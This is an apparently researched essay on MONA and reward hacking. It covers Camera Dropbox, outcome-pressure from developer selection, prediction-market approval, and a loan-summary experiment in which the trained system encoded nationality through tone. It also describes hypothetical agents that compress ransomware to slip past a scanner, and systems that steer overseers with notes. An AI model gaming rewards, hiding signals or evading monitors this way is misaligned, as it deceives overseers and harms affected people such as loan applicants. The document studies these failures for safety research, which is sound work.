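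Farquhar and colleagues also advise developers of current systems against full-horizon training with a monitor in the reward unless they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

### Two boxes and a camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. The system is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. If the system first blocks the camera's line of sight with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties never total more than 0.5, and getting the second box in always increases the score.

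The simulated overseer's approval in this task is based on what the designers want. The researchers calculated the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box. They used that policy's value function as the approval. To imitate less competent overseers, they added random noise to the approval.

They then varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. With perfect forecasts and a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the system pushed a single box into the hole. With long horizons, it learned to block the camera. Noisy forecasts made systems with short horizons fail more often, so they needed longer horizons to do well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. Without approval, the system needed a longer horizon to solve the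 task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

The longest safe horizon depends on the hack. In a version with translucent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes were needed to block the camera, from one to three. When the hack required more boxes, the horizon could be longer without the system learning the hack. Outside an experiment, developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious guess.

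These results came from a method that calculates the best policy exactly. The researchers also trained neural networks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that learns from trial and error. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the final rates from data that DeepMind released:

| Behaviour at the end of training | Ordinary PPO | MONA with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
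| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The stark contrast may partly reflect the choice of runs. Farquhar and colleagues plot the PPO trial with the highest observed reward out of three, and hacking raises that reward. Two of their three ordinary trials learned to hack. If the released data come from the plotted runs, the 91.5% shows how thoroughly ordinary PPO hacks once it has found the hack, but is little evidence of how often it finds the hack.

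In a further experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training removed this behaviour and taught the intended one in about as many steps as training from scratch. MONA can therefore succeed even when the system has already learned the hack.

### Hacks that fit inside one step

Approval offers no such protection against a hack completed within a single rated action. In the coding task, the system can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened in the experiments, and more often with ordinary training than with MONA. The penalty for long programs discourages this hack, but MONA itself does not, because the program earns its reward immediately.

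Farquhar and colleagues consider this the easier problem. A system has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, it can also drift into situations that nobody understands, where people may trust the score because they have no other way to judge what the system is doing. The researchers therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough that they can evaluate it accurately and that the system can't do unacceptable harm within it. They concede that this could severely constrain systems far more capable than people, and that nobody knows how severely.

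The size of a step is harder to judge in Karnofsky's version. The proposal may be a single sentence, but hours of unreadable thinking may have gone into making it look good. Byrnes expects the system's explanations to grow more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, or even disinformation where auditors can't check the facts. Karnofsky replies that a system which oversells its proposals is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. MONA involves a similar trade-off. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the system could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this may make single-step hacking more likely.

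### Foreseeing the reward but missing the method

The defenders' argument also assumes that an overseer who can't see how a hack works won't see that it leads to a high reward either. Filan described the case in which this fails, where the overseer correctly predicts a high reward but overlooks the bad way of getting it, and so approves the step. An overseer who didn't notice that the step prepares a hack would give it no extra credit, and one who fully understood the hack would disapprove. In Filan's example, a system proposes to set up a company. The overseer can tell that the company will make money, because that is its purpose, but can't tell that it will do so by doing something bad.

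Lindner thought such cases would be uncommon when a person does the forecasting, because he found it hard to imagine someone predicting the future that well without noticing that the method is bad. He accepted that prediction markets could produce such cases, and he had no general way to design approval that rules them out.

Lindner gives a different answer to Ngo's example of the novel with hidden propaganda. He agrees that a policy that plants the propaganda could be optimal under myopic training, but he doubts that training would arrive at it, because the argument assumes a system that already plans far ahead and intends to deceive. Training moves in small steps from wherever the system begins, and each step has to earn approval.

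Filan replied with a deliberately far-fetched story in which small steps are enough to lead to a hack. A system that designs chemicals happens to make one that would leave the overseer slightly woozy and generous with approval. The overseer foresees giving a thumbs up and so gives one now, and training then reinforces making slightly stronger versions. Lindner found no flaw in the story. In his view, the overseer's approval already included some of the outcome reward, and the open question was how often a step that earns approval now also happens to prepare a hack.

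### Finding a hack by accident

Such coincidences are the reason the MONA paper has an appendix titled "No Guarantees". Even with perfect optimization, a myopic system may take the first step of a hack because the step looks good for some other reason. Suppose the canteen company's overseer likes short questionnaires and rates the vague one 0.7 instead of 0.5. With the 0.2 for handing it in, the vague questionnaire totals 0.9, against 0.8 for the demanding one. The assistant writes the vague questionnaire, and the cheapest caterer then scores best. The assistant carries out the whole scheme even though its reward for the questionnaire never included the canteen score.

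Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably lower the measured return. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths of three steps, in which a system that looks one step ahead gets 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The one-step system prefers 1 to −1 and eventually collects 91, while the two-step system compares −9 with 9 and picks the path that totals −91. A system with a short horizon can therefore reach a high measured return by luck, and if the measurement is flawed, it can reach a hack the same way.

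This is why Theorem 3.1 concerns incentives and does not guarantee behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because real outcomes that look good but are bad take some planning to bring about. The canteen scheme is a poor example of this because it needs only one lucky step. A twenty-step scheme would need the overseer to prefer the wrong action many times. That quickly becomes improbable if the overseer's mistakes are independent, but not if they all stem from one mistaken belief, as Ngo suggested.

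### What the limit costs

The same limit rules out good ideas that the overseer can't follow, such as the delivery company's opaque new routes. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, partly because these systems can't yet do much harm. Byrnes expects the limit to become a very serious drawback as systems grow more capable, and doubts that a system trained this way could do anything significant.

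One of his examples is an AI system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. To reward it properly, the auditor would have to recognise it, among perhaps a million similar proposals, as the one that moves the project forward. That could mean redoing much of the project, and the system has no goal of its own to get the aeroplane built.

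Requests for information are also hard to judge. Suppose the system proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't check whether the system is really unsure, so training favours purchases that look as if they would settle the system's doubts, whether or not they do. Byrnes's estimate assumes that future AI will learn roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, and he says the estimate may not apply to language models.

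Lindner is more hopeful because he finds it much easier to judge ideas than to have them. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have come up with it. A system trained on his approval might therefore become a better researcher than he is, and better still if more capable researchers gave the ratings.

Filan proposed an experiment that bears on this disagreement, which is to train a Go program with MONA, using a good amateur's judgement as the approval, and measure how far the program surpasses the amateur. Go has no flawed measurement to exploit, so any gap between this program and one trained on winning would come from the overseer's limited foresight. Lindner liked the idea and thought that such a program might reach a clearly superhuman level, though it would miss some exceptionally good moves.

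## The view that developers' choices restore outcome pressure

Developers can end up with a hack that the overseer never foresaw and training never rewarded. They rarely accept the first version of a system they train. Critics argue that if developers compare several versions and keep the one with the best results, the measure of results shapes the final system even though it was never used as a reward.

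### Training inside a search

Machine learning researchers describe such arrangements as two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the neural network, and the outer loop adjusts the settings under which the inner loop runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, writes this as one minimization inside another. The outer loop looks for the settings that lead to the smallest error on test data after the inner loop has run.

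Approval-based training fits the same pattern. Let d be a *design*, meaning everything the developers decide before training starts: the instructions for rating, the division of the task into steps, the choice of overseer and the optimization horizon. With a horizon of one step, the inner loop trains a policy π_d that picks, in each state, the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a; d)

The outer loop compares the trained policies and keeps the design

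d\* = argmax over d of M(π_d)

where M is a measure of results. M need not appear anywhere in the inner formula.

Suppose the canteen company now trains its assistant only on the overseer's ratings and uses the canteen score just to compare finished assistants. It has two sets of instructions for questionnaires, one favouring thoroughness and the other favouring brevity to save the staff time. It also has two sets for recommendations, one favouring good food and the other a low price. Each set sounds reasonable, and choosing one for questionnaires and one for recommendations gives four possible designs.

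| Instructions for the questionnaire | Instructions for the recommendation | What the assistant learns | Canteen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Good food | Demanding questionnaire, good caterer | 0.6 |
| Thoroughness | Low price | Demanding questionnaire, cheapest caterer | 0.3 |
| Brevity | Good food | Vague questionnaire, good caterer | 0.6 |
| Brevity | Low price | Vague questionnaire, cheapest caterer | 0.9 |

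The company keeps the last assistant, which carries out the full hack. Yet every update in all four training runs rewarded a step only for following the overseer's instructions. The two steps of the hack were linked only when the company compared the finished assistants. Theorem 3.1 still holds within each run, because the assistant could not gain reward by controlling the score, but it doesn't cover the company's choice between runs.

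A company that changes one thing at a time can also reach the hack, if it first makes a change that doesn't affect the score. When it starts with thoroughness and good food and switches to low price first, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and it switches back. If it tries brevity first, the score stays at 0.6, and the company may keep the shorter questionnaire because the staff like it. Switching to low price then completes the hack and raises the score to 0.9.

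Developers have also begun to automate the outer loop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes a system whose inner loop repeatedly revises an AI agent's *harness*, the software and instructions around the model, to improve the agent's work on a single task. The outer loop measures how quickly and how well the inner loop does this across many tasks, and revises the procedure it follows. Task performance guides both loops, so a revision that raised the score through a flaw in the task would count as progress.

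### A myopic learner under selection

An early experiment, reported in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), showed that an outer loop can bring back far-sighted behaviour that a myopic learner would not acquire alone. The paper studied systems that change their own inputs. If developers judge a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by predicting better or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. Myopic training is one way to keep a system from learning to change its readers, because the benefit only comes later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner would not learn to pursue it, even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if the learner would.

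Their clearest test is a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents only on the current round's reward, so a myopic agent should defect. An agent that cooperated failed the test, because it had learned to sacrifice reward now for reward later.

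The outer loop used *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and then randomly varies their settings, in this case the learning rate. It ranked the learners by their reward in the last round before each comparison.

The agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop but often did with it, especially when populations were large and comparisons were frequent. The populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents.

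Cooperators ranked higher even though the ranking used the reward from a single round, and defecting earns more in any single round. This happened because most agents had been playing the same way for a while by the time they were compared. A habitual cooperator earns 0 because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation, while a habitual defector earns −0.5 because it suffers from its own earlier defection. An agent that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5 once and then falls behind. The ranking therefore reflects consequences that the agent's own training left out. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that optimized the total reward over an interval, which produced cooperation too, but only when the interval was longer than one round.

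The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the agents through parallel copies of the game. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to whichever agent takes its place, so cooperating gives it no advantage in the ranking. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without the outer loop. In the worst remaining case, a population of 10 compared after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

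The remedy, context swapping, failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a type of article made readers more interested in it, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time and, every ten steps, copied the most accurate ones over the least accurate. The copying made accuracy improve faster, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and context swapping made little difference to it. Krueger and colleagues consider context swapping unsuitable here because the copies of the audience grow apart, so what works for one may not work for another.

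Population-based training selects policies more directly than choosing between rubrics does. It copies the parameters themselves, so it can pick out a far-sighted policy wherever one arises, whereas a developer who compares rubrics can affect the policy only through training. The experiment is therefore most relevant to developers who compare finished systems, such as repeated runs or different stages of the same run.

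Myopic agents also learned to cooperate without selection. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no credit for later rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled on cooperating most of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection −0.5, and its estimates for the two became nearly equal. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, but it shows that ignoring later rewards does not guarantee myopic behaviour even within a single run.

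### Why developers look at results

In practice, developers want to know whether their systems work, and customers want systems that do. This gives developers a reason to look at scores when choosing a rubric, although they could choose one just by reading it carefully, and nobody has to use population-based training. OpenAI's 2023 case for process supervision openly appeals to the desire for systems that work. OpenAI trained one reward model on ratings of individual steps and another on final answers. It then generated many solutions to each problem in a mathematics test and used each reward model to pick the best one. The solutions picked by the step-trained model had the right final answer more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

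An *alignment tax* is the loss in performance that a safety method causes. OpenAI warned that any such tax may hinder a method's adoption, because of the pressure to deploy the most capable model. In mathematics the tax was negative, meaning that process supervision performed better than outcome supervision, and OpenAI hoped this would encourage others to adopt process supervision. That is a sensible way to promote a safety method, but it makes adoption depend on the method's score. The same reasoning would favour outcome supervision in a field where it scored higher, and OpenAI said it did not know how far its result would extend beyond mathematics.

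Byrnes expects the tax to be very high for more capable systems. He imagines two companies, one whose chief executive insists on process-based supervision and one whose team may do whatever produces the most powerful AI, and asks how much more powerful the second company's system would be. For the systems of 2023, he thought it would perhaps be no more powerful, since those systems weren't much good at working things out for themselves. For systems that could transform the economy, he thinks the tax could be infinite, because auditors who haven't followed a project can't pick out the proposals that would move it forward. He worries that his objections have good answers he didn't look for hard enough.

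If Byrnes is right, the temptation to select by results will be strongest when systems are most capable, which is also when hacks could do the most harm. The first company's developers would see their system falling behind and try to catch up. They could train better overseers, but it would probably take fewer resources to lengthen the optimization horizon or let overseers see how earlier proposals turned out, and either change would restore outcome pressure.

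*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives a small-scale example of this situation. In it, Nathan Heath replaced the original experiment's perfect approval with a learned overseer made of two simple statistical models. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. Heath tried several training budgets, horizons and ways of calibrating the overseer. In the best run he reports, the system never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

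The comparison is rough, because that run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments lasted about a million. A system that fails at almost everything also has few chances to hack. Heath thinks longer training could either restore the system's ability or bring the hack back. Both would raise the measured return, so a developer who saw only that return would have trouble telling which had happened.

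### Ought's two attractors

Ought made the broader claim that outcome-based optimization is an *attractor*, a state towards which systems tend to drift. Developers begin with a sensible division of labour between components and track some overall metric. They could almost always improve that metric by training all the components together. Once they do, the components no longer have separate meanings, and nobody can check them one at a time.

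One of Ought's examples is a system that answers questions by searching the web. In a process-based version, one neural network writes the search queries, another selects relevant passages and a third summarises them, and each learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task. Developers could then train the first network to write whichever queries lead to highly rated answers, which Ought says is how OpenAI's WebGPT worked. Under that training, a query counts as good if people like the resulting answer, even if no careful researcher would have typed it.

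This goes further than keeping the best of several designs, because the final rating is used in the training updates. But developers who already choose their designs by a metric have accepted it as the measure of what works, so they may see little reason not to train on it as well.

Ought pointed out that image recognition and language processing began with structured systems made of meaningful parts, but networks trained end to end replaced them, and structured systems now do much worse on the standard tests. In 2022, Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their research taste favoured outcome-based methods even where these worked worse. If so, developers' choices could restore outcome pressure even without a performance gain.

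Against this, Ought suggested that process-based optimization could be an attractor too, because an advanced system might protect its own structure. Every change to such a system would start as a proposal with reasons. For example, one component might propose adjusting some weights merely because this improves an overall metric. Another component would weigh the costs and benefits and reject the proposal, because the adjusted part would no longer have a clear role that makes sense without reference to the metric.

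Ought conceded that this attractor looks much narrower than the other. The mechanism protects only the system that contains it, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and components without one. The evaluating component is also part of the design d, so a company that compares versions with and without it by their results will remove it once it blocks enough profitable changes. The mechanism therefore works only if somebody values the structure for its own sake or a law requires it.

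Ordinary economics may do more to keep components separate. A company that builds robot arms could train one large network to turn camera images into movements, or it could buy a general vision network and a general movement network and connect them. The second option would probably be cheaper because many customers share the cost of training each part. This favours components with stable, understandable roles, though each supplier may still have trained its component on outcomes.

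Ought expected things to go reasonably well if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transforms society, even if they still used small amounts of outcome optimization. It also expected the pressure to optimize for outcomes to weaken as people got better at building process-based systems.

### Choosing MONA by its score

In each of Farquhar and colleagues' three tasks, the ordinarily trained system hacked and achieved a higher measured return than the MONA system. A developer who trained one system with each method and kept the one with the higher return would have kept the hacking system every time. This is an inference from their data, since they didn't study how developers choose between training methods.

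Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA gets a lower return more or less by definition, because ordinary training optimizes the total return and MONA doesn't. A developer who selects by return will therefore tend to reject MONA whether or not the task contains a hack. The gap might come from good strategies that the overseer couldn't follow or from flaws in the measurement, and the developer can't tell which from the return alone.

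The inference also applies to the choice of horizon. In Camera Dropbox, getting the second box in always raises the return. A developer who tried one horizon after another and watched the return would see the biggest improvement at the horizons where the system learns to block the camera, and would have no reason, based on the return, to go back to an earlier one.

This view also applies to the choice of when to stop training. In the coding task, after 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinarily trained system was making fewer obvious mistakes, although its tests were already somewhat narrow. After about 500 steps, it was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program output its input unchanged. A developer who saved the system at intervals and kept the version with the highest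 return would probably have kept one of these later versions.

All this depends on the developer using the flawed measure. Farquhar and colleagues kept better tests out of training, and a developer who compared the coding systems on those tests would have chosen MONA. In the loan task, the high score was itself a warning, because the researchers knew that no honest system could average more than 0.4. The canteen company could protect itself similarly by judging the caterers that all four assistants recommend with one demanding questionnaire that none of the assistants wrote. The cheapest caterer would then score 0.3, and the company would keep an assistant that recommends the good one.

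So selection by results restores the hack only if the measure used for selection shares the flaw or fails to detect it. The researchers could avoid this because they had built the hacks and knew what to test for. When a company tells an agent to make money, there is no known maximum score, and nobody has a list of the ways the agent might cheat. Farquhar and colleagues want developers to "knowingly accept a possible reduction in observed performance" for the sake of properties that may be impossible to observe, which a developer who selects by observed performance can't do.

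### Standards that change with the results

An overseer who rates every step in advance can also form an outer loop by seeing the results of earlier rounds of training and changing the standard for the next.

Suppose the canteen overseer starts by rating the demanding questionnaire 0.6 and the vague one 0.5. After each round of training, the overseer moves each rating a tenth of the way towards the average canteen score that followed questionnaires of that kind. This average is 0.6 for demanding questionnaires and 0.9 for vague ones, because some assistants still write vague questionnaires and then hire the cheapest caterer. The demanding questionnaire's rating stays at 0.6, while the vague one's rises to 0.54, then 0.576, then about 0.608. After three revisions the vague questionnaire has the higher rating, and MONA trains the assistant to write it. The overseer's approval now depends on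 the results of earlier questionnaires, even though no questionnaire was rewarded for its own result.

Psychological research suggests that people give results too much weight when they judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described other people's decisions to students, including medical decisions and gambles for money, and told them how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the outcome was no reason to judge the decision differently. They still rated the thinking behind it as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. The students who were asked about this felt that they shouldn't consider outcomes, but they did so anyway.

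An overseer with this bias would overrate any step that happened to precede a high score, and good intentions might not prevent this. The experiments are indirect evidence because the students judged single decisions whose outcomes they already knew, while a MONA overseer judges new steps whose outcomes are not yet known. The bias would matter only if it carried over from cases the overseer has seen to the standard applied to new ones.

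Revising standards in light of results can also make a system safer. If the company discovers that a vague questionnaire hid a case of food poisoning, the overseer should rate vague questionnaires lower from then on. Farquhar and colleagues use the term *patching* for the general practice, in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behaviour. They consider patching a reasonable strategy for current systems. But it works only if developers recognise the bad behaviour, can correct it without spoiling the system, and can replace the system before it does serious harm.

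Patching also leaves in place the hacks that nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make money and discovers that it can email ransomware. A scanner checks everything the agent sends for malicious code. If developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code does not make a step look more useful to the overseer.

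Developers weaken this protection when they choose which agents to release. Suppose they train ten agents with MONA, each under a different overseer. None of the overseers recognises malicious code, and all ten agents end up sending it. One overseer happens to like compact attachments, so the agent trained under that overseer compresses everything it sends. The scanner misses the compressed code but flags the other nine agents, so the developers discard those nine and release the tenth.

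## Whether approval depends on what actually happens

An overseer can rate the canteen questionnaire on the day the assistant submits it, or a month later, once the canteen score is in. People might call both ratings approval, but they train different behaviour. Suppose the overseer gives the vague questionnaire 0.5 on the first day. That rating stays at 0.5 whether the assistant goes on to hire a good caterer, for a canteen score of 0.6, or the cheapest one, for 0.9. If the overseer instead waits and copies the final score, the rating is 0.6 or 0.9, so the vague questionnaire becomes more rewarding once the assistant has learned to hire the cheapest caterer.

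One way to test whether approval depends on outcomes is to hold fixed everything the overseer could know when the step was proposed, vary what happens afterwards, and check whether the approval changes. If it does, the approval is a score computed from what happened, whatever it is called. The test is not enough by itself, because a very good forecaster can match that score without seeing it. It also matters who makes the forecast and what they are trying to predict.

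Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe. They expect approval that depends more on outcomes to produce higher measured rewards, though some of those rewards will come from hacks. They also expect it to be less safe, because training can then find strategies that are harder to understand.

### Forecasts by the overseer

In the most cautious version, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves of a step if it would help. The canteen overseer would hire a good caterer and then want to know what the staff thought of the food, so the demanding questionnaire is more useful than the vague one. A hack gets no credit if it depends on later steps the overseer would never take, but the assistant can still make a single step look better than it is. The drawback is that the overseer must be able to carry out the whole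 plan, which rules out any strategy that only the system could complete.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this too conservative for most purposes, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have made. In their next construction, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues, without observing what the system then does. They expect this will often be the right choice and say their main experiments used this kind of approval.

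The overseer now has to predict what a system that may be more capable than the overseer will do, and can foresee that it will succeed without foreseeing how. Filan gave Lindner an example in which an AI system sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, and tells it what to aim for. Suppose the canteen assistant proposes letting a purchasing program choose the caterer so as to maximize the canteen score. The overseer reads the program's instructions, sees that they set the right target and correctly expects a high score, but can't work out which caterer the program will choose. Approving the program on this basis amounts to approving in advance whatever raises the score. Lindner agreed that the outcome reward enters the approval this way. A rule against approving new optimizers would be hard to apply because, as Filan pointed out, even talking with your friends creates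 one in some sense.

### Buying a better forecast

The overseer can also delegate the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. With a market, a hack can be approved even if every trader is honest and the overseer is careful.

Suppose the overseer in the loan task opens a market for each summary, with a contract that pays what the decision based on that summary earns, 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The overseer uses the contract's price, which reflects what traders expect the decision to earn, as the approval for the summary. A decision based on a neutral summary earns at most 0.4 on average, so its contract trades at about 0.4. Now suppose the system writes a summary whose tone reveals the applicant's nationality, and has learned to read that tone when it makes the decision. The decision will almost certainly match the label, so the contract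 is worth nearly 1. A trader who notices can buy at 0.4 and gain almost 0.6 per contract, and these purchases push the price towards 1. Myopic training then favours the coded summary, with an approval near 1, over the neutral one, with about 0.4.

The overseer sees only the price. The trader who found the code has no reason to explain it and would lose money by explaining it before buying. Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests when you can't check their work. In this construction, MONA keeps the system's plans understandable to the predictor, but that doesn't help the overseer if the predictor doesn't explain them.

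More traders can make this worse. Lindner told Filan that a market might still be safe if every participant overlooked bad paths to a high reward, as an ordinary overseer would, but that it might fail if some of them noticed such a path. The knowledge that makes the forecast more accurate also allows the hack to be approved.

The overseer wouldn't solve the problem by paying traders according to a human judgement of the finished work instead of the measured reward. Lindner thinks that future reward would affect present incentives in the same way if a market or a perfect simulator predicted the future and people then rated the predicted outcome. Traders would bid up any step that leads to work people will like, even if people will like it only because they have missed something.

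The market still passes the test of changing what happens afterwards, because traders settle on a price before the system decides on the loan, so a different decision could not alter the approval for the summary. Farquhar and colleagues include prediction markets among the ways to get high-quality approval, and say that the main thing to avoid is using the actual outcome of the system's actions. Their loan example shows that this rule is necessary but not sufficient, because the predictor must also either miss the hacks that the overseer misses or report them. A research team that has to explain its forecast in writing seems safer than a market, which gives only a number, although the team could still leave out what it would rather not mention.

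### Playing the task to the end

In the remaining constructions, the overseer bases approval on the outcome of a completed task instead of a forecast. In one, the overseer takes over after the system's step, finishes the task in a realistic simulator or the real environment, and uses the resulting reward as approval. In another, the system finishes the task in a simulator. At the extreme, the overseer lets the system finish in the real environment and calculates approval from the final reward as ordinary reinforcement learning would, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and removes its benefit.

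In the canteen example, the approval for the two questionnaires differs between the six. Suppose the assistant has learned to hire the cheapest caterer after a vague questionnaire, and traders have noticed this but the overseer hasn't.

| Source of approval | Demanding questionnaire | Vague questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer forecasts finishing the task personally | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Overseer forecasts how useful the step is to the assistant | 0.6 | 0.5 |
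| Market forecasts the canteen score | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Overseer finishes the task | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Assistant finishes the task in an accurate simulator | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Assistant finishes the task in reality | 0.6 | 0.9 |

When the overseer finishes the task, both questionnaires score 0.6 because the overseer hires the good caterer. A hack that the overseer would almost never complete therefore earns nothing extra. But the overseer may complete a hack unknowingly. Suppose the assistant attaches a note about the tight budget to the questionnaire, and the note makes the overseer choose the cheapest caterer half the time. With a vague questionnaire, the average score is now

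0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

With a demanding questionnaire, the same note lowers the average to 0.45. Training therefore rewards combining a vague questionnaire with a note that steers the overseer. An overseer who only forecast the rest of the task would probably not expect to be swayed by a note, so the note would add little to the approval.

A simulator gives some protection by leaving things out. If it models caterers and staff but not the company's survey software, the assistant gains nothing in training from tampering with that software. The assistant still gains from the vague questionnaire, because the simulator includes everything involved in that hack. Farquhar and colleagues call this construction better than nothing and remark that developers could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

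The table also shows why the order of safety is only rough. In this example the market does worse than an overseer who finishes the task, although only the overseer sees a result. Approval can come to favor the hack because someone plays the task out, or because the prediction assumes that the system will continue the task with its existing habits. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* says the MONA paper conjectures that safety declines steadily from one construction to the next. The MONA paper's own wording is weaker, and the canteen numbers show that a strict version would be false.

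### A frozen model makes the loan decision

Farquhar and colleagues tested the version in which someone else finishes the task. They used MONA to train a system to write loan summaries. In one condition, a language model rated each summary, as in the main experiment. In the other, a frozen model, which no longer learns, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary.

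This design seems sensible because the system can't set up its own later decision when the frozen model makes the one that counts. A 2020 paper by Uesato and others had already described a related idea, decoupled approval, as a way to stop systems from tampering with their feedback. But the system quickly adapted to the frozen model. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model decided accordingly, so changing only the nationality on an application changed the decisions.

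A system that had learned the same trick through ordinary reinforcement learning needed only a change of emphasis, as two summaries from the main experiment show. A teacher earns $61,468 a year, spends $61,113 and asks for a loan of $5,000. When the application describes her as Welsh, which in the invented data means that the right answer is to accept, the system writes that she has a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it describes her as English, which means reject, the system writes that she has very little disposable income. Both summaries give the same income and expenses. In other cases, the system made an applicant look worse by dwelling on missing information, such as a credit history.

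A frozen reader needs no secret agreement with the writer to respond to tone. Any reader who takes a worried summary as a reason for caution will do, which is why freezing the reader offers so little protection. In the causal influence diagram from the MONA paper, the frozen model adds a path

a₁ → s₁ → frozen model's decision → r_A

The summary now affects the decision, which affects a reward that counts, so the system has a control incentive over the decision. The horizon is still one step, but the reward for that step now depends on its result.

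Another test suggests why this pressure may have been strong. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a frozen model and subtracted the reward for its decisions from the reward for the trained system's own decisions. For the MONA system the difference was about 50%, which they connect to the system's neutral summaries. If a frozen model makes poor use of neutral summaries, a system whose approval depends on that model could earn much more approval by writing in a more suggestive tone.

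The experiment covered one task with two steps and used a language model as the overseer. A human loan officer might be harder to sway or notice that the tone didn't fit the figures. The result still refutes the idea that myopic training is enough by itself, because hacking returned under myopic training when the source of the approval changed.

The score for the frozen model's decisions was also flawed because it rewarded decisions that followed nationality. When the score is sound, accurate forecasts of consequences can be harmless. The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox was more exact than any human forecast, but it didn't lead to hacking because it came from the corrected reward. Developers who have such a reward for a real task hardly need MONA, but the case confirms that accurate forecasts are harmful only when they predict the wrong quantity.

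### Step labels made from finished solutions

Developers who want ratings for individual steps often let a model finish the work many times and count the successes. Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example from mathematics. To label a step in a solution, the method samples several completions from that point and checks how many reach the right answer. If k of N completions succeed, the step can receive the label

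k / N

which is an estimate of V_π(s′), the chance that the completing model π will succeed from the new state. The estimate is noisy when N is small. With eight completions and a true chance of one half, its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18.

When labels come from completions, no person judges whether the step makes sense. Like AutoPSV's labels, they are based on final answers, so Farquhar and colleagues don't accept them as approval. Of the six constructions, this one comes closest to letting the system finish the task. In mathematics, the simulation doesn't differ from reality, because continuing a solution is the task itself.

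In school arithmetic, it matters little that approval depends on outcomes, because the answer key is right and no step in the solution can change it. The labels will sometimes give a faulty step a high score because later steps tend to correct it. If seven of eight completions recover from an error, the faulty step gets 0.875, where a human annotator would have marked it wrong. This is a reason to expect some sloppy reasoning, but it gives the system no way to corrupt the measurement.

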